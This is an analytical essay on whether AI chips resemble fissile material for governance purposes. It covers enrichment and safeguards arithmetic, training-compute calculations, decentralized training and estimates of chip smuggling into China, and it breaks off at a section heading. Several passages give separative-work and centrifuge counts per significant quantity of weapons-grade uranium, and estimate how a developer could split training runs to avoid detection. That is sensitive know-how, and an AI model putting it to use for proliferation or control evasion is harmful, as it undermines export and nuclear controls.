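# Where the nuclear analogy fails for AI chips: divisibility, remote access, copyable outputs and fast depreciation

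## The comparison between AI chips and fissile material, and what it assumes

AI chips are processors built for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as Nvidia's H100. Fissile materials, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and no nuclear weapon works without them. Many proposals for governing AI compare the two. The argument is that states have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material. Since advanced AI also depends on a scarce physical input, states could slow the spread of dangerous AI by controlling chips.

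The comparison has spread well beyond academic papers. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) judges that the nuclear analogy has prevailed over at least fifty others and is now everywhere in government rhetoric and media accounts of AI. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, likened selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, replied in April that "It's a lousy analogy", as quoted by NDTV. Tom's Hardware reported his reasoning in May. He said that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors, and that he recommends them to his family but would not recommend atomic bombs. He also rejected the comparison of AI computing power with enriched uranium, according to Hong, a reporter for Digital Today.

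A chip is plainly not a bomb, but it is harder to say whether it resembles the fissile material inside one. This second comparison deserves more attention. Huang's remark about his family does not settle it, because the control proposals concern data-centre processors, which hardly any private person owns.

### How nuclear control works

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that differ slightly in mass. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238. Only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent, can sustain a chain reaction on its own. Most power reactors need fuel with a larger share of uranium-235, today around 5 percent, and weapon designers want more than 90 percent.

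Enrichment means raising that share. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass. Operators feed a uranium gas into centrifuges whose rotors spin at least 50,000 times a minute. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. That gas goes to the next centrifuge, which enriches it a little more. Each machine adds so little that a useful result takes hundreds or thousands of them.

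Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) defines the SWU as the standard measure of the effort required to separate uranium isotopes. To calculate it, engineers assign each kilogram of uranium a value V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is its uranium-235 share. The separative work is the total value of the product and waste minus the total value of the uranium fed into the plant.

In the May 2026 explainer *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, Holdren calculates the feed and enrichment work required by a plant that starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. Because no atoms disappear, the feed needed per kilogram of product is (product share − waste share) / (feed share − waste share), where each share is the proportion of uranium-235. A kilogram of reactor fuel at 5 percent requires 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium and 7.29 separative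 work units (SWU). A kilogram of uranium at 93 percent, the level bomb designers are said to prefer, requires 232 kilograms and 202 SWU.

One consequence surprises most people. Suppose a state already has reactor fuel at 5 percent and decides to take it to 93. Each kilogram of the final product uses up 19.7 kilograms of that fuel, into which the plant has already put 143.6 SWU, and only 58 SWU remain to be done. So 71 percent of the work towards weapons-grade uranium lies behind a country that has merely made reactor fuel. Holdren also calculates that one large reactor needs about 146,000 SWU of enrichment a year, while a simple bomb with 50 kilograms of 93 percent uranium needs about 10,000. The centrifuges that fuel the reactor could enrich the uranium for some fifteen such bombs a year instead. (Plutonium offers another route. Reactors create it out of uranium-238, and a reprocessing plant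 can separate it from the spent fuel.)

Controlling only finished bomb material would therefore come far too late. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material from a much earlier stage, through measures known as safeguards. Under a comprehensive agreement, safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. The system is built on material accountancy. Operators measure what enters, stays in and leaves a facility, and inspectors compare the records with what they find, using seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They are looking for diversion, which under a comprehensive agreement means removing material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, a government that cannot account for its plutonium is in trouble whatever it did with the material.

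Inspectors also need to know how large a loss would matter. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming everything else was ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts |
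|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low enriched uranium (under 20 percent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The uranium figures cover only the uranium-235 in the material. A year's fuel for Holdren's large reactor, 20,000 kilograms at 5 percent, contains 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, or about thirteen significant quantities. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran reportedly held 440 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent. That stock contained 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. Making one such quantity at 93 percent from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU, a year's work for roughly 110 modern commercial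 centrifuges.

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed to build a bomb, although people often assume it is. It also differs from a critical mass, because it allows for material lost in manufacturing. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms, while the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4. Inspectors must come often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits, so cutting the IAEA's figure from 8 to 4 kilograms would require about twice as many inspections from an agency that Moore describes as chronically underfunded. The figure therefore depends partly on physics and partly on how much inspection states decide to pay for.

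In addition to safeguards, exporting countries restrict sales of the means to produce fissile material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of such countries, lists materials and equipment and agrees on the conditions under which its members will sell them.

### Chips, compute and models

Compute is the amount of calculation that AI chips do. For one chip, it equals the chip's speed, in operations per second, multiplied by the time it runs. The usual unit for AI is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOPs per second performs 8.64 × 10^19 in a day.

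Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, they run very large amounts of data through a neural network and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it, called model weights, until its outputs improve. After training, the weights are a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running the model is called inference, and it happens every time a user asks a chatbot a question.

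Training a leading model occupies thousands or tens of thousands of chips at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) mentions one cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It estimates that a single copy of a finished model might need only a few dozen chips. Once millions of people use a model, though, running it (inference) can take more computing in total than training it did. By 2021, Amazon's cloud business had already put inference at 90 percent of its workload.

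Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms (the procedures that turn data into a model). Data and algorithms are information, so once somebody has published them, others can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Hardware is therefore the obvious choice for a government that wants to control an input to AI.

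### The argument for treating chips like uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare how enriched uranium and AI models are produced. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into low or highly enriched uranium. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long and expensive, and an outsider could in principle monitor them. The resulting uranium and models have both peaceful and harmful uses.

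Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) state the conclusion more boldly in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The main goal of what they call compute security is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Their targets are terrorist groups and small pariah states. Against a rival the size of China, they rely mainly on deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage the other's most destabilising AI projects. Their use of the comparison is therefore narrower than the quotation suggests, and easier to defend.

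The argument assumes that chips are a necessary input, as fissile material is for a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues point to a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its results on standard tests. They add that the relationship between compute and performance has held while compute grew by fifteen orders of magnitude, and that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. This is good evidence that more compute makes better models, but weaker evidence that a dangerous model requires any particular amount. Sastry and colleagues themselves expect progress in hardware and software to lower the cost of reaching a given capability, and they note that some specialised systems perform impressively with little compute. There is no equivalent trend for fissile material, since even improved bomb designs still require plutonium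 or uranium.

The comparison is stronger on difficulty of manufacture. The most advanced chips depend on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and these took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A newcomer cannot build a competing industry in a year or two, and even existing producers find it hard to raise output quickly.

There are also very few producers, which makes chips look easier to control than nuclear technology. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the finer generations of chips, and Samsung had the rest. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the ultraviolet machines. Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processor design was above 90 percent in 2023. By comparison, Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's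 list. Unlike the properties of uranium, however, market shares can change.

Chips are also physical objects. Officials can count them and look up their specifications, and whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting the cable. Computing time used by one user is unavailable to anyone else. Large clusters are also hard to hide, since they fill buildings the size of several football fields and need their own power supply. The two papers infer from these properties that governments could know where the chips are and deny them to particular buyers.

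These premises draw support from the record of nuclear control. Sastry and colleagues observe that the world has produced a good deal of nuclear power and has seen no act of nuclear terrorism in nearly eighty years, for which the control regime "likely" deserves "some credit". The hedge is appropriate because nobody can observe what would have happened over the same period without the regime.

They are equally open about where the comparison gives way:

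- A chip is the place where processing happens, which makes it more like a centrifuge than like the uranium inside.
- Enriched uranium has a narrow range of uses, and a capable model has a very wide one.
- Chips are not radioactive, so customs officers cannot pick them up with the detectors that find nuclear material at a port, and much of the inspectors' method depends on measuring radiation.
- The release of model weights has no obvious nuclear parallel.
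- Today's nuclear rules grew up over decades, mostly in response to crises, and form a patchwork that states still fight over.

The point about centrifuges exposes a disagreement that neither paper discusses at length. Sastry and colleagues compare the trained model to highly enriched uranium and place chips further upstream, while Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips themselves to enriched uranium. Nuclear controls treat these stages differently, since inspectors account for material by the kilogram, whereas centrifuges fall under export lists and checks on plant design. A government that adopted the phrase "treat chips like uranium" would therefore still have to decide which set of rules to borrow.

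### The critics and a reply

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, grant that a bomb and a large AI model both need finite physical inputs, and that few actors have enough computing power to build advanced models. They find no other important similarities. A country can run civil reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so there is a line between a peaceful programme and a military one. They see no such line in AI, where the same system that helps a chemist find a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

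Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that inspections modelled on the IAEA's would not work on AI because it is essentially software. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, by contrast, leave signatures so distinctive that routine inspections can detect the tiniest traces and expose a secret programme. Their argument is persuasive for AI models but applies less to chips, which are hardware. The proposals above focus on chips for this reason.

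Horowitz and Kahn attack the comparison most directly in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They first point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, while the application of nuclear technology that matters most in world politics is a weapon. Their central objection is that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that a group of states can reliably keep from everyone else. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get without them. Computing power comes closest to being such an input, and they acknowledge that few companies make the best chips. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware.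 If free models slightly behind the leading ones are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, a state also has less reason to collect restricted chips.

Part of this dispute is about the word "excludable." Sastry and colleagues mean that whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, while Horowitz and Kahn mean that a club of states can permanently keep the whole technology from a determined outsider. Chips can easily be excludable in the first sense but not the second. Smuggling alone does not settle the dispute, because nuclear controls are evaded too, and North Korea built up its arsenal partly through illegal procurement networks. The remaining difference is how long control lasts. Horowitz and Kahn hold that export controls give a country a window before its competitors catch up, and Sastry and colleagues likewise suggest that controlling compute may affect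 when a capability spreads more than whether it does. A control that delays the spread of a capability by a few years may well be worth having, but it differs from the control of plutonium, which has continued since the 1940s.

Horowitz and Kahn's other objection is that AI's usefulness rises by degrees with its performance, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude bomb transforms how other states treat its owner. They allow that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might one day bring a sharp break, but they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues do offer a continuous nuclear parallel when they write that compute determines AI capability much as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. This parallel weakens the analogy more than it supports it, because non-proliferation policy has always aimed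 chiefly to stop states from getting a first bomb, rather than to limit yield, and AI may have no comparable threshold.

Hatz (2025) offers a different answer to the critics in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of them do not need the two technologies to be very alike. Some borrow vocabulary, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they reworked mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction". Others draw warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union refused, and one study in the review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance and that an AI agreement with the same flaw would also fail. Radical proposals from that period also help make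 equally ambitious ideas for AI respectable enough to discuss. Hatz argues that even a failed comparison is useful, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

This seems right as a defence of the research, but it does not justify every policy the research has inspired, and Hatz does not claim that it does. She separates these uses from the direct transfer of nuclear policies, which would require the two technologies to be closely similar. Licensing chips and keeping inventories of them, as states do with enriched uranium, is direct transfer. The case for it depends on whether chips share the particular properties that make nuclear rules work, and a general sense that both technologies are powerful and risky adds little to that case.

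### Five assumptions behind nuclear control

Nuclear control rests on the assumption that there is a fixed dangerous quantity of material. A chain reaction needs a certain mass, so inspectors can concentrate on losses that approach the amount needed for a bomb and worry less about smaller ones. States can ask the IAEA to exempt gram quantities of fissionable material used as sensors in instruments. The significant quantity is a rounded number, and experts debate whether it should be 4 kilograms or 8, but they don't dispute that such a number exists.

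It also assumes that the material's form shows its use. Uranium enriched to 5 percent is reactor fuel and cannot explode without further enrichment, while enrichment to 93 percent strongly suggests a weapon. The IAEA draws its line at 20 percent and sets its quantities and deadlines accordingly. Holdren's 71 percent figure shows that this line is a weaker barrier than it appears. Still, an inspector who takes a sample can tell which side of the line it falls on without guessing what the owner intends.

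In this system, whoever holds the material controls its use. Nobody can use plutonium in a vault on one continent to make a bomb on another. Inspectors can therefore infer who could use the material from where it is. The rules on transfers rest on the same idea. When nuclear material moves to another country, safeguards in the sending state end once the receiving state has taken over responsibility for it.

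Nuclear control also assumes that the product is a physical object, as highly enriched uranium and bombs are. A second bomb requires more material, which takes more feed and separative work to produce, and a state that wants to give a bomb away has to move it. Knowledge does spread, but Sastry and colleagues cite historical cases in which information about weapon design was not enough to produce a weapon. The regime can survive a leaked blueprint because whoever obtains it still needs the fissile material.

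The last assumption is that the controlled material stays dangerous for a long time. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years and plutonium-239 one of about 24,000, so both remain dangerous on any timescale that matters to a government. Safeguards on material that stays in a country's nuclear programme end only when the IAEA determines that it has been consumed, diluted until it is useless for nuclear purposes, or made practically irrecoverable. This long life justifies the cost of keeping exact accounts for decades, since a kilogram of highly enriched uranium that an inspector missed thirty years ago would be just as useful to a bomb-maker today.

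## Divisibility and the lack of a fixed dangerous quantity

Plutonium is easy to divide. A thief could take 8 kilograms from a plant in eighty lots of 100 grams and still have 8 kilograms after combining them. Inspectors therefore look for gradual losses as well as sudden ones. If divisibility distinguishes chips from fissile material, it has to mean more than the ability to split up a stockpile.

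A stricter definition of divisibility separates chips from fissile material. A good is divisible for a given purpose if a smaller amount still serves that purpose, only less well or more slowly. Fissile material fails this test for bombs because its usefulness is zero below a minimum mass, then jumps once that mass is reached. A state with only 100 grams of plutonium cannot make a bomb. Below the minimum, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split another nucleus, and the chain reaction dies out. Designers can lower the minimum by compressing the metal or surrounding it with a material that reflects neutrons back, but they cannot remove it. Chips are divisible for computing, since even 100 of them provide a little compute.

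The usefulness of compute rises with quantity without a sudden jump. A developer who loses half its chips can train the same model for twice as long, or train a somewhat weaker model in the same time. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a developer with half the leaders' compute would be about five months behind them, and one with a tenth would be about seventeen months behind. A government might well want to impose such delays on a rival, but they differ from even a small shortage of fissile material, which can prevent the rival from building a bomb at all.

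Particular abilities may still have compute thresholds. A model might fail every time at some kind of cyberattack until its training compute passes a certain level. But nobody can derive that level from physics, and it falls as algorithms improve. Governments can pick a number anyway, as US officials did for rented compute in November 2026. The IAEA's significant quantity is also partly a choice, as the argument over 4 or 8 kilograms shows, but physics constrains that choice.

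### The arithmetic of a training run

The compute that goes into a training run is the product of four numbers:

compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

A chip's peak rate is the most operations it can perform each second. Utilisation is the fraction of that rate the chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

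A realistic size for a large training run is 10^26 FLOP. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) puts current language models at about 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and their training data at about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to correct it. That gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that uses all its parameters on every token.

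An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at peak, or about 3.5 × 10^19 per day at 40 percent utilisation. Performing 10^26 operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which a developer can supply with 29,000 chips for 100 days or 7,900 chips for a year.

Adding chips shortens a training run less than proportionally. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports the training speed of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 to 4,096 processors. At the largest scale, efficiency was about 80 percent of the ideal, so 128 times as many processors gave roughly 102 times the speed. Utilisation is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes 30 percent for one very large site, and at that rate the 100-day run would need 39,000 chips instead of 29,000.

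Training a model also requires a minimum number of chips, much as a bomb needs a minimum mass of material, but the number depends on the model, and a developer with fewer chips can train a smaller one. A trillion parameters at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a model of that size takes 25 chips. Training it takes several times more, because the chips must also store corrections and running averages for every parameter, but even a couple of hundred chips is a tiny fraction of 29,000.

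By the same arithmetic, an inspector who counts chips learns little about what their owner has made with them. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI took to train GPT-4 in 2022. Microsoft could instead use all that capacity to train one much larger model. An inspector who knows the number of chips knows how fast they can compute, but has to find out separately how long they ran and what they were used for.

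### Chips compared with centrifuges

Plutonium is the wrong thing to hold this against, though. A chip processes data and comes out of the job unchanged, as a centrifuge does with uranium gas. Sastry and colleagues make this point briefly. It deserves a proper test, because enrichment obeys nearly the same formula:

separative work = number of centrifuges × output per centrifuge per year × years

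One significant quantity of uranium at 93 percent takes about 5,400 SWU from natural uranium, and a modern commercial centrifuge does about 50 SWU a year. The two trades between machines and time then look like this:

| Time available | H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP | Centrifuges needed for one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 1,300 |
| 100 days | 29,000 | 400 |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 110 |
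| 10 years | 790 | 11 |

Both columns fall in the same proportion because both quantities are a rate multiplied by a time. There is no fixed number at which either machine becomes dangerous. Centrifuges also have a practical floor. One centrifuge enriches the gas so slightly that eleven of them would have to process the same uranium again and again, with losses each time, so nobody would choose to make a bomb that way.

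A head start helps in enrichment too. If the plant starts with reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent, only about 1,560 SWU remain, and 31 centrifuges can finish in a year. Governments have still managed to regulate centrifuges by number. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges of an early type that does roughly 1 SWU a year. Those machines would have needed a little over a year to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium, which was about as much warning as the negotiators wanted.

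The comparison between chips and fissile material therefore fails on divisibility, but the comparison between chips and centrifuges mostly holds. The difference is that the negotiators in the Iranian case could start from a target of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and work back to 5,400 SWU, and from there to a number of centrifuges. A negotiator who wanted to cap chips would have to choose the target first. With a target of 10^26 FLOP, the table above gives 7,900 chips for a one-year run. A target of 10^25 FLOP would give 790, and there is no physical reason to prefer either target.

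Chips that work together can also be much farther apart than centrifuges. Centrifuges stand in one hall because they pass uranium gas to one another through pipes, and a cable can carry data between chips much further than a pipe can usefully carry the gas.

### Whether training needs one large site

A defender of chip controls can accept all of this and still argue that engineering sets a threshold, even though physics does not. Sastry and colleagues call compute detectable because large-scale AI often needs thousands of chips in one cluster that uses a lot of power. If so, small, scattered lots of chips would be of little use for the most capable models.

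The reason lies in how developers train across many chips. In the common method, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different data. After every step the groups pool their corrections to keep the copies identical, and none can start the next step until the exchange is complete. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, this requires delays of a few millionths of a second and links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. One slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

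The method is impractical over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Each exchange of data would take about eight days, and the model needed about 235,000 exchanges, so training would have taken about 5,000 years.

Researchers have found ways to train a model across several sites while exchanging much less data. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends only the net change in its weights. A coordinating program combines the changes and sends the result back. In the 2023 experiments, sites trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut traffic by as much as 500-fold with a small loss in quality.

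In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) described a version in which the sites no longer wait for one another. Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can roughly supply. Training ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation over such links. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, those trained with the new method averaged 64.1 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for those trained the ordinary way.

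*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, reports matching quality at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters when the work is split among eight groups of chips. It also reports that a system of 1.2 million chips would spend 88 percent of its time on useful work despite constant hardware failures, against 58 percent for the conventional approach. This second result is weaker evidence because the team simulated the failures and the 1.2 million chips, and ran on the order of a thousand real ones. The matched run that used the most compute, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, some 3,300 times less than the 10^26 example.

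Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research went further and let strangers take part. They coordinated 330 machines over the internet, most of them with consumer graphics processors, to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Each participant held at most one slice of the model, so a machine too small for the whole model could still contribute. The system processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing capacity as a cluster of H100s in one place would have, so it needed about 1.6 times as much compute for the same training.

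Epoch AI estimates that using DiLoCo to split a training run across eight sites instead of one is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. The 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP in the training example would then need about 43,000 H100s instead of 29,000, or about 5,400 per site. At the power draw of the 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe, each site would use about 7 megawatts before cooling, compared with 36 for the undivided run at a single site. A 7-megawatt data centre does not stand out, so a developer willing to buy 50% more chips could avoid most of the visibility that the argument relies on.

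Extending this much further would be a mistake. Epoch AI extends the same trend to 10,000 locations and gets a penalty of about six, which works out at 17 H100s per location. Those 17 chips have about 1.4 terabytes of memory in total, too little to hold a trillion-parameter model, so the developer would also have to split the model, as Avraham and colleagues did, and accept whatever further penalty that brings. The eight-site figure is also an extrapolation, from models far smaller than the leading ones.

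Actual training runs over the internet remain small. At the end of 2025, the largest had used about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4. The biggest active network Epoch AI found was running at 9 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take three and a half years, while the largest single data centres could finish it in about four days. Internet training had been growing about twentyfold a year, much faster than training at the leading companies, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small firms will gather enough hardware to catch up this decade.

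Large companies, by contrast, split their runs because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that limits on power and cooling are driving the biggest clusters beyond single data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* judges it technically feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Each site would average over 400 megawatts, so anyone with satellite pictures could find it. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres. It also infers that splitting a run must still have significant drawbacks, because companies still want giant sites. The inference is reasonable, although companies also need giant sites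 to serve their customers.

So the counter-argument holds well for the very largest runs, which need large sites even when developers divide them, and for hobbyists, since even thousands of them cannot yet match a data centre. It is weakest for a developer who has a handful of medium-sized sites and is content to stay a year or two behind the leaders.

It also applies only to training. A finished model runs on a few dozen chips, and separate copies don't need to communicate. Some newer training methods can also be split up this way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and a program adjusts the weights according to which attempts succeed. The attempts can run on chips anywhere. The company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025, and the scattered machines that generated the attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated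 the weights. Developers who do more of their training by this method depend less on keeping all their chips together.

### Missing chips and missing plutonium

If small lots of chips are useful, small losses add up, so it matters how many chips have escaped control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The most careful public estimate of evasion, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that chips with the combined capacity of 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3 percent of the world's.

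The researchers estimated the total in two ways. They added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled that sum up to account for undetected cases. Separately, they estimated the size of the resale market inside China. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

That agreement is reassuring, but the two are not fully independent, since both rely on journalists and may count some of the same chips. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Many of the allegations are still unproven in court, and some chips that left legal channels may never have reached China.

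Older estimates overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. In the same study, online listings in China implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS researchers considered the data patchy and probably unreliable (CNAS 2025).

Newer figures are higher. On December 4, 2026, the semiconductor analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware reports the same claim as a chip count in *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. Part of the increase over Epoch AI's median may be another year of smuggling. Nvidia's Jensen Huang long maintained that there was no evidence of smuggling, but Dent (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips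 were shipped to China* that he has now told US legislators that chips were diverted there.

Some of the evidence comes from discrepancies between countries' customs records. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos and colleagues find a discrepancy of at least $11 billion in the trade data for 2026. Such gaps also have innocent causes. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so a server that travels through a third country appears in one country's records of their trade but not the other's. The figures also include ordinary servers, which China is free to buy. Nanos and colleagues argue from the high average price per unit that many of the machines must contain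 AI chips, which is plausible but doesn't establish how many.

Nuclear accountants routinely deal with gaps of this kind. They define material unaccounted for as the opening stock plus everything that came in, minus everything that went out and the closing stock. In a plant that handles plutonium as liquid and powder, the result is almost never zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste.

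Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and the annual balance has a standard error of 1 percent. That error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors want a 95 percent chance of noticing a theft and will accept a false alarm 5 percent of the time, the missing amount has to reach about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kilograms, which is enough for 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure. To detect smaller thefts, inspectors have to rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks. In 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that its older plant at Tokai had yielded 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over a quarter of a century. It later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms without anyone having found a theft.

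*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a similar episode with chips. In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000, which left about 50,000, or 37 percent, missing. After visiting more warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't publish a number. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China legally since the US began to allow those sales in December 2025.

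The two shortfalls have different causes. Plutonium in solution can only be measured, with some error, whereas chips are separate objects that an auditor can count exactly. In principle, chip accounts should be much more accurate than those of a reprocessing plant. They are worse because owners have had no general duty to declare their chips and admit an international inspector.

Nuclear inspectors have had trouble with undeclared material as well. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older safeguards system, built around declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection. States then gave inspectors wider powers, and Baker knows of no major failure where the strengthened system applies. Smuggled chips are more like Iraq's hidden sites than the residue in Tokai's pipes, so better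 accounting at declared data centres would not find them.

An inspector who finds plutonium missing can divide the shortfall by 8 kilograms and report how many bombs it might make. There is no equivalent figure for chips, because fewer chips can complete the same run over a longer time. By Epoch AI's count, the 50,000 chips that the Megaspeed audit at first failed to find had the capacity of about 111,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, they could complete the 10^26-operation run in 26 days, and a tenth of them could complete it in 260 days.

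## Fungibility and the lack of a visible mark of use

A good is fungible when one unit can replace another without loss to the user. H100s are fungible because any one can do the work of any other, so a buyer of smuggled H100s does not care which ones arrive. A fungible good need not be divisible. One 8-kilogram lot of plutonium can replace another of the same composition, but a much smaller lot is useless for a bomb. Fungibility also differs from dual use, which means that a good has both peaceful and harmful uses. A research reactor is dual-use, but reactors vary too much for one to replace another.

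Traded uranium is about as fungible as crude oil, despite all its seals and paperwork, and regulators have designed their accounts around this fungibility.

### Tracking uranium without tracking atoms

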